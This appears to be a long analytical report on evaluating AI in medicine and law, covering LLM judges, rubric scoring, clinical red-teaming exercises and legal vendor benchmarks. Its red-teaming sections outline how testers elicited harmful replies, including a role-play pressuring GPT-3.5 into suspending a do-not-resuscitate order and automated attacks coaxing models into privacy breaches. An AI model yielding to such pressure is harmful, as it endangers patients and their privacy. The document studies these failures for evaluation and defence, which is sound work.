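Yang and colleagues recorded who graded the answers in the 71 medical studies they reviewed. The "reliability" in their title means whether people can trust the answers, not whether graders agree. In 51 studies, every grader was a clinician from the same specialty. Twenty-two studies had one or two graders, 25 had three to five, and 21 had six or more. Some of the clinicians rated how empathetic or understandable an answer would be to patients, which patients could have judged better.

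Graders often received little instruction. The most common scale, used in 24 studies, ran from 1 to 5, and a grader who doesn't know what separates a 3 from a 4 has to decide alone. Five studies reported such problems, including graders who interpreted the same criterion differently, could not tell neighbouring ratings apart or had too little training. Yang and colleagues recommend a definition and sample answers for each score, with practice rounds before grading. The review did not record how many of the 71 studies measured agreement between graders, so the size of the problem is unknown.

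### HealthBench and its judge

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is probably the best-known attempt to grade open-ended medical answers on a large scale. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reports that OpenAI recruited 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries, to write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 realistic health conversations. Each criterion carries points, which can be negative for harmful advice. When OpenAI released the benchmark, the best model scored 0.60 overall and 0.32 on a set of 1,000 harder conversations.

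OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks the answers because no team of doctors could mark that many for every new model. It judges whether the reply in each conversation meets each criterion. A typical conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a rival Chinese benchmark.

OpenAI compared the judge's decisions with physicians' and published a macro-F1 of 0.709. For each verdict, "met" or "not met", this score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the cases deserving it the judge finds. The two verdicts count equally, so a judge can't score well by passing everything. Random guessing would score 0.50, so the judge is about two-fifths of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. It still agreed with physicians better than the average physician did in five of the benchmark's seven themes.

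This result supports GPT-4.1 as a judge more than it supports the benchmark. GPT-4.1 appears to be a fair substitute for one typical doctor, but doctors often disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion. A gap of two or three points between chatbots on such a scale therefore gives a hospital little reason to prefer one. The test also used doctors' opinions as its standard, so it could not show whether replies with high scores are safer for patients.

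A later version, HealthBench Professional, covers questions that clinicians ask. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases in which the model writes the next reply in a conversation with a clinician, again with rubrics that physicians wrote for each case. Its scores, from 0 to 100, include an adjustment for length, which is sensible even if the judge is perfectly fair, because a long answer can earn points just by mentioning more things. The questions and criteria are new, so the earlier agreement figure may not apply to them.

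Critics of HealthBench have concentrated on its criteria. *GAPS* (2025) objects that physicians wrote and weighted each item by hand, without a transparent reason for ranking one above another or a formal link to medical evidence. It proposes generating rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines. GAPS is a competing benchmark, and its approach would still require judgment about the weights, because guidelines don't state how many points to deduct for a missed drug interaction. But its criticism of HealthBench is fair, because the weights determine the score and a buyer can check them only against another doctor's opinion.

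### Why correlation is weaker than agreement

Developers often defend an LLM judge by showing that its scores correlate with experts' scores. For MedThink-Bench, for example, experts wrote step-by-step reasoning for 500 difficult medical questions, and a language model uses their notes to grade other models' reasoning. Its scores correlate strongly with clinicians' scores, but Jiang and colleagues call the result promising rather than settled, because correlation is a weaker standard than agreement.

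Correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a judge gave every answer exactly 30 points more than a doctor did, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the two never gave the same score. Such a judge could rank chatbots correctly but would be useless for deciding whether any had reached a pass mark.

*Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of chatbots that respond to health misinformation, reports both correlation and agreement for the same judge. Three PhD students in health informatics rated 100 replies, and the researchers compared their average ratings with the judge's scores. The rank correlation was 0.72. The rounded scores matched 73% of the time, but agreement after correction for chance was only 0.55. The researchers call the judge "a reliable proxy for human evaluation at scale", which seems too strong given that level of agreement.

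Grades from an exam in Poland show how much correlation and agreement can differ. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public procurement. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment in an invented case. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both graded the drafts. GPT-4o used criteria taken from the committee's documents and a correct legal analysis.

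| Model that wrote the draft | Committee's score (pass mark 50) | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three drafts, while GPT-4o's scores were high enough to pass them all comfortably. Yet the two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.80. A correlation over three drafts is nearly meaningless as a statistic, but it shows that two graders' scores can correlate well even when they disagree on every pass/fail decision.

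The committee and GPT-4o gave similar scores for style but very different scores for law. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave every draft zero, while GPT-4o gave every draft 28 points out of 30. The models that wrote the drafts had cited statutes that don't exist and applied real ones to the wrong issues. The committee said GPT-4.1's draft "looks legitimate until you read it carefully," and GPT-4o's high scores seem to reflect that appearance.

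Karp and colleagues conclude that it is too early to use language models as graders in law. Their evidence comes from one case, three drafts and one model grader from 2024, so it can't show how often model graders fail in this way or whether newer ones still do. But it is a good reason to compare any model grader with human examiners before relying on it.

### How far to trust a judge

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest audit of LLM judges so far, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. None of its three tests was medical. In one, MT-Bench, the judge picks which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. In another, JudgeBench, one answer is objectively better, for example because its mathematics is correct. The table covers four of the judges, including the two that graded HealthBench and the Polish exam.

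| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, raw agreement | JudgeBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Polish exam) | 83% | 0.45 | 67% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 (HealthBench) | 83% | 0.45 | 75% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 96% | 0.88 |

Norman and colleagues emphasise the gap between raw agreement and kappa, which was 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge on MT-Bench. Chance, which they give as the cause, explains only part of the gap. They estimate that random verdicts would agree about a third of the time, in which case 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, not 0.48. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which they excluded from raw agreement but apparently included in kappa. The advice to report kappa is still sound.

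The differences between judges matter more to a hospital. All four perform similarly on MT-Bench, but the two from early 2026 do far better on JudgeBench than the older two. A vendor that cites a judge's results on one test may be hiding poor results on another, and grading with GPT-4o is harder to justify than it was in 2024, now that better judges are available.

The audit also found judges that were both consistent and biased. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, gave almost identical verdicts when it repeated the test (0.992), but the position of the answers strongly affected its choice. The audit found little sign that judges prefer longer answers, an older concern, at least when they compared two answers side by side.

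Medical studies raise the more specific concern that LLM judges are too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four LLM judges and several clinicians decide whether 50 replies handled uncertainty appropriately. One strict clinician approved 52%, and each judge approved significantly more, by 14 to 32 percentage points. The gap was smaller against the most lenient clinician, so part of it reflects disagreement among clinicians. Adding more judges would not have helped, since all four erred in the same direction.

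Bergamaschi and colleagues publish enough detail to show that their Gemini judge's high overall agreement with physicians also hid missed faults. On a four-point scale, the judge gave the same rating as a physician to 178 of 200 management plans (89%). Most of the plans were good, so chance agreement was high, and kappa, which corrects for this, works out at about 0.67. The physicians found some fault with 42 plans, and the judge gave 13 of those (31%) full marks. Only one plan had a major error, which the judge caught, so the study can't show how reliably the judge catches dangerous errors.

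Even these figures may overstate the judge's performance. The team adjusted the judge's instructions using the same 200 plans, and the physicians saw an early version of its rating before they confirmed or corrected it. A fair test would use new plans and physicians who had not seen the judge's ratings.

There is also evidence in favour of LLM judges. In MedHELM, a collection of 35 medical benchmarks, a panel of LLM judges had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, slightly above the 0.43 between clinicians. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that such a panel matched an expert panel's scores more closely than a second human panel did, although the second panel rescored only 30 cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that agreement with experts was often moderate to strong where researchers had checked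 it, but varied widely between tasks.

Part of that variation may come from how much the judge has to decide. In the study by Ismail and colleagues, three LLM judges marked narrow statements as met or not met, and agreed with the clinicians on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 decisions. The study doesn't report kappa, but it would be roughly 0.85 to 0.89 if the judges, like the clinicians, marked about 38% of the statements as met. The clinicians rechecked any item on which two or more judges disagreed with them, so the agreement figures may also be too high. Agreement was still far better than in the Polish study, where GPT-4o had to award up to 30 points for a criterion as broad as the use of legal provisions. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing broad ratings with yes-or-no questions raised raw agreement among 12 judge models by 0.45.

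Disagreement between judges can also help developers find vague criteria. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), judges disagreed on 16% of the criteria, and an independent expert had already marked the most disputed ones as too vague. The developers send such criteria back to experts for rewriting, which is cheaper than having doctors reread every criterion.

### What an average hides

Even when graders agree perfectly, an average score can hide where a chatbot fails. If eight of every 100 test questions concern emergencies, a chatbot can fail all eight and still score 92%.

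Ismail and colleagues looked for this pattern in current models. Clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios, including a cardiac arrest during brain surgery and a ruptured artery at a hospital with no vascular surgeon. They broke the ideal answers into 184 statements and weighted each from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The table shows the share each model met.

| Weight | Number of items | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
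|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

The three models met 80% to 90% of the trivial items but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the critical ones. All three missed the same 55 of the 108 critical items. In one scenario, they all failed to connect a patient's kidney injury with the combination of a painkiller, a diuretic and a blood pressure drug.

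Ismail and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priority, but the table supports a narrower claim. Scores do not decline steadily between weights 3 and 5, and the models did about as well on critical items as on moderately important ones. The contrast depends on 11 easy items at the top. The models met every item on style and seven of the eight on following instructions, so the clearest finding is that their answers are well formatted but omit much of the medical content.

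The percentages are also low partly because of how the team chose its scenarios. It kept a scenario only if the three models averaged below 0.60. Five scenarios are also too few to estimate how often models fail in ordinary practice. One of them, about a woman with twins, pre-eclampsia and asthma, accounts for 33 of the 55 items that every model missed. Without it, the share of critical items that every model missed falls from 51% to 31%.

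Part of that scenario involved labetalol, a standard drug for pre-eclampsia that can narrow the airways in people with asthma. The models ruled it out, but the clinicians wanted them to weigh the risk against the benefit. Another panel might have penalized the models' caution less.

In this study the average hid little. Because most of the items were critical, the models' overall scores were 37%, 38% and 47%, low enough to alarm a buyer. The same performance would score much higher on a rubric with the opposite mix. With 100 trivial items and 20 critical ones, all counted equally, Claude's pass rates would give it about 82%, even though it would miss more than half of the critical items.

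Giving important criteria more weight helps, but a model can still offset a missed emergency with enough minor points. ClinConsensus gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten of its 30 criteria, but a long answer can meet that threshold and still omit a safety-critical item. Jiang and colleagues instead propose capping the score of any answer with such an omission at a fixed limit, whatever else it gets right.

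Capping the score of any reply that fails a critical item suits medicine, since a clear explanation does not compensate for a fatal dose. It also makes the grading of those few items much more important. If a judge wrongly decides that a reply told the patient to call an ambulance, the cap doesn't apply and the dangerous reply keeps its high score. Developers who use caps would therefore need to report grader agreement on the critical items separately, because a kappa calculated over the whole rubric can hide disagreement on them.

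## What red-teaming exercises have and have not shown

A chatbot with a high average score can still give dangerous advice in a few situations, and red-teamers look for those situations. In medicine, the red team is usually a group of clinicians and engineers who spend an afternoon trying to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. Increasingly, another AI system does this automatically.

### How an exercise runs

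In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise at Stanford University with 80 participants. Each team had at least one doctor and one technical expert. The teams wrote difficult but realistic requests, such as summarising a patient's notes or suggesting a treatment. The organisers ruled out instructions that nobody would give in a clinic, such as telling the model to be a racist doctor.

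A reply counted as inappropriate if it could harm a patient, disclosed private information, contained a factual error or perpetuated a stereotype. The teams graded the replies, then two medical students checked each one and a third settled disagreements. The organisers published the prompts with the reviewers' comments, so anyone can run them on a newer model.

Each of the 376 prompts went to four versions of ChatGPT, and 303 of the 1,504 replies (20.1%) were inappropriate. About half of those contained factual errors. GPT-3.5, for example, calculated that a pregnant teenager whose last period began on 1 September would be due on 30 November. The reviewers flagged 71 replies, or 4.7% of the total, as a risk to patients' safety.

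### Why the failure rate is not a forecast

Red-teamers choose questions they expect to cause trouble, rather than fixing them in advance as benchmark developers do. They can prove that a failure exists, but not how often users will meet it. In one exercise, 20.1% of responses were inappropriate, but people had written the prompts to be hard. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a later review, leaves this out and gives 20.1% as the share of inappropriate responses "in medical contexts". A hospital that relied on the review might expect one bad reply in five. The true rate could be far lower for routine questions, or higher if patients write in ways the participants didn't think of.

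Even comparing two red-teaming results is difficult. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for doing so. The rates being compared must estimate the same quantity, which requires the same kinds of attempts under the same rules, and the judge must correctly recognise a failure. They liken breaking the first condition to a medical study that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, which would be unfair however much data the study had.

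### The clinicians' workshop

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop held before a conference in August 2024. Forty-six participants, 18 of them with a clinical background, split into 12 groups and had about two hours to test GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 1.5, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B. The organisers asked them to act as well-meaning clinicians rather than attackers, because a doctor treating a patient has no reason to trick the software.

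The groups reported 32 prompts that produced potentially harmful replies. The most common problems were invented facts and misread images (six prompts each), followed by wrong medical knowledge and anchoring, which means fixating on a misleading detail (five each). In one case of anchoring, a group told GPT-4o that it was a joint-replacement surgeon and described a woman with knee pain. GPT-4o recommended a knee replacement, although her symptoms pointed to sciatica or an inflamed bursa. Another group uploaded the same X-ray twice, labelled "before" and "after" surgery, and GPT-4o praised the improvement.

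Two to four months later, the organisers ran the prompts again on the original models and on the others, adding a smaller version of Llama:

| Model | Failing prompts reported at the workshop | Failed again on the same model | Failed on prompts reported for other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 12 of 17 | 4 of 14 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 9 | 8 of 9 | 16 of 22 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 3 of 6 | 14 of 20 |
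| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 4 of 5 | 11 of 21 |
| Llama 3 8B | not used | – | 17 of 26 |

On the same model, 27 of 37 failures (73%) recurred, and 62 of 103 tests (60%) on a different model produced the same failure. All five models failed the knee case. Model updates or ordinary variation between replies may explain why the other ten failures did not recur.

The table also shows why a count of failures is a poor way to choose between products. GPT-4o had the most reported failures, but mainly because participants preferred to use it. It failed least often on prompts that had caused other models to fail. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge this bias and point out that the groups recorded only bad replies, so the results can't show how common harmful replies are.

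### Automated red-teaming

A workshop takes dozens of people, so some researchers have AI systems write the difficult prompts and grade the replies. Pan, Jian and colleagues tested 15 models this way in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), and added a sixteenth for the robustness test. The models included OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025.

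| Area | Test set | What counted as a failure | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 100 exam questions per model, all answered correctly at first | A wrong answer to an altered version, within five rounds | 94% |
| Privacy | 81 requests that would breach privacy rules | Complying with the request | 86%, or 67% after a reminder to follow privacy law |
| Bias | 415 clinical questions | A different answer after a change that should not matter | 81% after a misleading suggestion, 24% after a change to the patient's identity |
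| Hallucination | 131 prompts on which older models had failed | A factual or reasoning error | 74% |

These rates are alarming, but each depends heavily on how the team built the test. The exam questions came from MedQA, itself a weak guide to performance on real cases, and the attacking system could try again whenever the model answered correctly. Suppose a model has a 43% chance of failing each altered question, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails at least once in five attempts is

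1 − (1 − 0.43)⁵ ≈ 0.94

so a model that usually copes with a single altered question could still end up with a failure rate of 94%. The most effective alteration was to reverse the question, for instance by asking which treatment is *not* suitable. Pan and colleagues themselves rate this as unlikely in practice and use it to test reasoning.

In a further test, which is harder to dismiss, the team changed 192 open-ended HealthBench cases in ways closer to real use, such as adding irrelevant details or a mistyped lab value. The attacking system had only one attempt per case, aimed at a criterion the model had previously met. The six best models still failed more than 70% of the time.

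The 81% for bias comes from adding a sentence that nudged the model towards a different answer, such as a senior colleague's opinion, so it is not a measure of discrimination. The 24% is more relevant to a hospital worried about unequal treatment, but even that figure comes from tests in which the attacking system picked the label it predicted was most likely to change the answer.

### How the team checked its judges

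A computer could compare the chosen options for the exam and bias questions, and language models judged the rest. The privacy judge agreed with two physicians' consensus on 186 of 200 replies (93.0%), and the HealthBench judge agreed with physicians on 189 of 197 (95.9%). Judges built on Claude, from a different company, gave similar verdicts in both areas. Most such studies report weaker checks. However, Pan and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.952 as evidence for the privacy judge, while their methods section gives that figure for the agreement between the two physicians.

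The hallucination judge was weaker, classifying 81.9% of 260 replies correctly. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the good replies. A version built on Claude agreed much less with the physicians' labels (a kappa of 0.369, against 0.638). The 74% appears to include a correction for the judge's errors, because the uncorrected averages for commercial and open models combine to about 67%.

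The full set of tests costs about $33 to $42 in model usage fees, apparently per model. This low cost helps explain why these studies are multiplying. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), three clinicians wrote 1,500 scenarios, and the team ran 690 of them on eleven models. *The PIEE Cycle* proposes another red-teaming framework for clinical decisions.

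### The charge of security theater

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether red-teaming was "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. They studied six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming involves and no standard for reporting it. Testers found problems in every exercise, but none of the exercises led to a decision to withhold the model.

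The researchers objected to treating red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern, but noted that each exercise had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. To improve the practice, they published questions for organisers, such as who is on the team, how long it has, and what it will disclose.

Reporting has improved since then, at least in the best medical exercises. Balazadeh and colleagues published their answers to many of those questions, and Chang and colleagues released their whole dataset. Microsoft's team responded to sceptics with *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on the team's own case studies. The case studies are useful to other red teams, but they don't test whether products that pass an exercise do less harm.

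*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) partly answers how far the organisers of an exercise determine its result. The study reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then had an AI attacker follow 45 versions of the instructions against five models. Across 20,812 attempts, the attacker succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. Instructions that defined harm were associated with a lower success rate (15.1%, against 18.7% for those that did not). The kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as the choice of model (1.31).

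Other features of the instructions that came with the examples and definitions may explain part of the difference. People may also respond to instructions differently from an AI attacker. Still, the results support the recommendation to publish the instructions with the failure rate. If an organiser asks only about privacy, for example, readers can't infer from a clean report that the system handles drug doses safely.

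### Law and education

Few red-teaming exercises in law and education have been published. In *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper describes a service that looks for ways a client's AI system might break the law. This differs from checking whether a legal research tool gives lawyers bad advice. DLA Piper sells the service, so its account is not independent evidence that the method works. There seems to be no exercise in which lawyers tested legal AI tools and published the failures.

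AI failures in legal practice are unusually well documented. According to the Law Gazette (2026), a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 1,598 court cases involving AI-invented content by 9 June 2026. A red team could check whether its exercise produces the same kinds of errors. The database can't provide a failure rate, because it includes only errors that a court noticed and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble.

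In education, Tech Policy Press' *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* describes a workshop where participants practised on a simulated history assistant. The workshop taught them the method and did not measure a product that schools use. *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (2024) reports on safeguards for chats with Rori, a mathematics tutor used mainly in four West and East African countries. It includes data from more than 8,000 students. Records like these would let researchers compare the failures that a red team predicts with what children type.

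### What validation would require

To validate a red-teaming protocol, researchers would first need to have a second team follow it and see whether that team finds the same failures. Pan and colleagues repeated their robustness tests three times on three models and got similar rates, but they used the same software and the same kinds of alteration each time. A different team may reach a different verdict. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) found that how fair each model appeared depended on the choice of red team.

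Two teams can also give a rough idea of what both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If one team finds 30 distinct failures, another finds 20, and ten are on both lists, the estimated total is

30 × 20 / 10 = 60

The two teams have found 40 failures between them, so about 20 remain. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. Two groups of doctors will probably try many of the same obvious things, in which case more than 20 remain.

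The protocol should also require the team to count every attempt, including those the chatbot handled well, so that the failures have a known denominator. To estimate how often users will encounter a failure, the team would have to add a random sample of real messages. If it found no failures in 300 such messages, the true rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%, by a standard rule of thumb. A hospital that receives 10,000 messages a month could then have up to 100 bad replies a month.

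The most demanding requirement, as for any framework, is to compare red-teaming results with incidents in use. Researchers could check whether the chatbots with more failures did more harm, and whether the red team had found the kinds of failure that patients later met. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends a step in this direction, pairing red-teaming with field testing to see whether the weaknesses appear in regular use. The medical exercises described here made no such comparison, and incomplete incident reporting would make one difficult.

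### The value of one confirmed failure

Red-teamers can fairly argue that a serious failure matters even if no one has validated the protocol that found it. In the Stanford exercise, a participant played the relative of a dying man who had refused resuscitation. The relative demanded that the doctor reverse the decision and threatened to sue. GPT-3.5, playing the doctor, agreed to suspend the do-not-resuscitate order for the night. A hospital doesn't need to know how often this happens to conclude that the chatbot should have no say over such orders.

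This defence is right if clinicians agree the reply is dangerous and the failure recurs when they try again. The hospital can then show the vendor the conversation, ask for a fix and keep the chatbot away from that task in the meantime. It should test the fix with reworded requests, since the vendor may have dealt with only the original wording and left the underlying fault.

Prompts that a chatbot handles well are also worth keeping. GPT-3.5 gave acceptable replies to 279 of the 376 Stanford prompts, but 81 of those 279 (29%) drew an inappropriate reply from at least one newer version. A hospital that reruns only the old failures after an update would miss these new failures.

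## Law: vendors' own tests against independent ones

A law firm that wants an AI research tool faces much the same problem as a hospital judging a product by its brochure, but it has less public evidence to go on. Academics have mostly tested general language models on simplified legal tasks. Vendors test the products that firms buy, but they choose which results to publish. Vals AI, which independently tests AI systems, has compared legal products, but only those whose makers agreed to take part.

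### Legal work reduced to labels

*A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) examined 140 papers on language models in law from March 2023 to February 2025. Researchers turned much of the legal work into classification tasks, in which the model picks a label. Of the 24 studies on predicting court judgments, 23 used classification, typically with two labels such as guilty and not guilty, and only six included any legal reasoning. Studies of legal compliance usually asked for a yes or no, and few let the model answer "unclear". Studies of legal advice more often required long written answers.

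The most common metrics were F1 (41.4% of studies), recall (32.1%), accuracy (30.7%) and precision (30%). F1, which OpenAI also used to check HealthBench's judge, combines precision (the share of flagged items that are right) with recall (the share of relevant items the model finds). These metrics work well for a narrow job, such as finding every contract clause that lets the other side terminate, but they can't show whether a memo gives a client good advice.

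Even on narrow tasks, a model's score depends on how a program grades its free-text answers. In one of the studies, a model's precision on legal questions was 35% when its answers had to match the expected wording exactly, 73% when the program accepted alternative names, and 81.2% when it accepted approximate matches.

Kelsall and colleagues consider this research remote from practice for several reasons. Researchers write skilful prompts, while members of the public who tried Google's Bard typed things like "Tenant rights". Practising lawyers sometimes grade the answers but rarely help design the test. Comparing a model's output with one lawyer's answer is also a poor test of quality, because lawyers disagree. When a group of experienced lawyers looked for conflicting clauses in contracts, together they found 43 conflicts, but only two of the lawyers marked similar ones.

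The review recommends keeping benchmarks as a first filter and testing tools inside law firms and with the people who will use them. This advice is reasonable, but the review did not check whether models with better F1 scores also do better in practice. It also searched only one database, with a few simple phrases, so its percentages are approximate. A later survey, *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also found that accuracy tests relied mainly on exams and judgment prediction.

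### Six choices behind a score

*There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines who makes benchmarks and what they stand to gain. It identifies six choices that every benchmark developer makes, each of which can change the result.

| Choice | How it can change what buyers learn |
|---|---|
| Task | A test of summaries leaves out drafting and research |
| Test items | Easy questions raise every product's score |
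| How testers run the system | Google reported that Gemini beat GPT-4 on MMLU after using a nonstandard prompting method, but GPT-4 won under standard conditions |
| Measurements | A model for spotting collapsed lungs scored 0.87 overall but 0.77 on untreated patients, who were in the most danger (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
| Systems included | Meta entered a different version of its model in a popular chatbot ranking from the one it released |
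| Transparency | Outsiders can check published questions, but developers can train on them |

Guha and colleagues call a market "legible" if the products people commonly use have public benchmark results. They argue that legal AI is illegible, because a firm can't look up how often the research tools from Westlaw, LexisNexis or Harvey invent a case. Testing is expensive because lawyers have to grade the answers. The right answer to a question about eviction can also differ between counties and change from year to year.

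The paper, which appeared in July 2026, also states that no public benchmarks exist for drafting briefs, marking up contracts or answering research questions. That was already out of date, because Harvey had released its benchmark in May. But much of the newer testing ranks general models rather than legal products, so the paper's main complaint still holds.

### Two error rates for one company's tool

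In the paper's first case, Thomson Reuters had promoted a legal research tool as "avoiding" hallucinations. An academic team found that the tool hallucinated in 33% of test queries. The company responded by publishing an internal error rate, 10%, for the first time.

Both figures could be correct. Suppose the tool fails on 5% of routine questions and 45% of difficult ones, such as questions based on a false premise. A test with 70% difficult questions would give

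0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 45% = 33%

and a test with 12.5% difficult questions would give

0.875 × 5% + 0.125 × 45% = 10%

These proportions are invented, and the two teams may also have defined an error differently. The academics published information about their questions, but without the same information from Thomson Reuters, nobody can tell which explanation is right or which figure is closer to what a particular firm would experience. A firm that handles mostly routine questions might see an error rate near 10%, while a firm that takes unusual appeals might see one above 33%.

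Christopher Manning and Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the academic test, so they are not neutral. But their argument doesn't depend on which figure is right, because the company could settle the matter by describing its test set.

### 94% on an easy task

The second case is a press release from Paxton AI, headlined "Paxton AI achieves 94%+ accuracy on Stanford Hallucination Benchmark." Paxton's tool checks whether a later case treats an earlier one favourably or unfavourably. Lawyers need to know this because they can't safely rely on a precedent that another court has rejected. An earlier study had found serious errors in established products that do the same job.

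But the test only covered whether a case explicitly overruled another. Guha and colleagues point out that a "bag-of-words" model, which ignores the order of words in a passage, gets nearly all of these questions right, presumably by looking for words like "overruled". The 94% provides no evidence about the hard cases, in which a court quietly narrows a precedent or declines to follow it.

A vendor can guard against this by publishing the score of a very simple method next to its own. If counting words gets 97%, a buyer will see that the vendor's 94% is unimpressive.

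### Who wrote the tests and who graded them

Three vendors promoted their own benchmarks in 2026. Thomson Reuters described CoCoBench in Alexander's *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (2026). LegalOn, which sells contract review software, described its test in *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don't*, a sponsored article by its chief executive, Lewis. Harvey announced its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra's *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026). The table compares these benchmarks with the two studies of legal products that Vals AI published in 2025.

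| Test | Who wrote the tasks | Who graded | What is public | Was the sponsor's product ranked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoBench | Lawyers working with Thomson Reuters | Software and experienced lawyers | The method, an example and selected results | Tested, but without rivals' scores |
| LegalOn's contract review test | LegalOn | An LLM judge, with lawyers checking a sample | A free report | Yes, first |
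| Harvey's LAB | Harvey, starting from real client matters | An LLM judge using experts' criteria | The code and some of the tasks | No, the first results covered general models |
| Vals AI's 2025 studies | Large law firms supplied material for the first | Outside reviewers, including law firms and academics | Reports, without the results vendors withheld | Vals had no product in the tests |

More than 100 legal experts contributed to the tasks Thomson Reuters uses to test its product, CoCounsel Legal. Alexander's *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (2026), a company post, reports that lawyers reviewed the product on 50 complex tasks and preferred its answer to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of them. The post doesn't break down the rest into answers that were as good, slightly worse or unusable, and a firm would most want to know about the unusable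 ones. The company's lawyer-editors maintain the legal content CoCounsel uses and also help set the standard for judging it, so the product may do better on this test than on work from lawyers who think differently.

LegalOn tested its product against 11 AI models in 3,282 comparisons. The judge did not know which system had written each review, and LegalOn ran every comparison in both orders to keep position from affecting the result. But LegalOn's product checked each contract one provision at a time, while the other models had to apply all the guidelines to the whole contract in one pass. The comparison is fair for a lawyer who would otherwise paste a whole contract into a chatbot, though it can't show whether LegalOn's product beats the same models when they also get one provision at a time.

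LegalOn led the next model by 87 points on an Elo scale, the kind of rating used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, that lead corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. The score measures preference, but each guideline had a yes-or-no answer, so lawyers could have agreed on the correct answers in advance and LegalOn could have reported each system's error rate.

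### When one mistake fails the task

In Harvey's benchmark, an agent (an AI system that works through many steps by itself) gets a short instruction and a folder of documents. One task is to review a fictional company's contracts before a $458 million takeover and write a memo on the risks. The benchmark has 1,250 tasks and more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. The agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion for it, because a memo that misses a serious risk could derail a deal.

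This rule makes scores hard to interpret. If an agent met 97% of the criteria and its failures were independent, it would pass

0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 16%

of the tasks. When Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, first ran its version of the benchmark, the best model passed 14.2% and the next best 7.5%. Those figures are consistent with models that meet the great majority of criteria, and also with models that do a few tasks perfectly and most of them badly. The two cases have very different implications for a supervising lawyer, so the share of criteria met should accompany the pass rate.

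Mistakes by the judge add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of criteria, a perfect memo with 60 criteria would pass only about 55% of the time. Harvey's announcement doesn't report how often its judge agrees with lawyers, but *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which also uses all-or-nothing grading, compared its judge, GPT-5.4, with three lawyers on 341 criteria. The judge had a false-negative rate of 7.0%, but its verdicts on whole answers still matched the lawyers' majority in 86.7% of cases (a kappa of 0.71), about as well as individual lawyers' verdicts did. That test had about eight criteria per answer, so the result may not apply to a rubric with 60.

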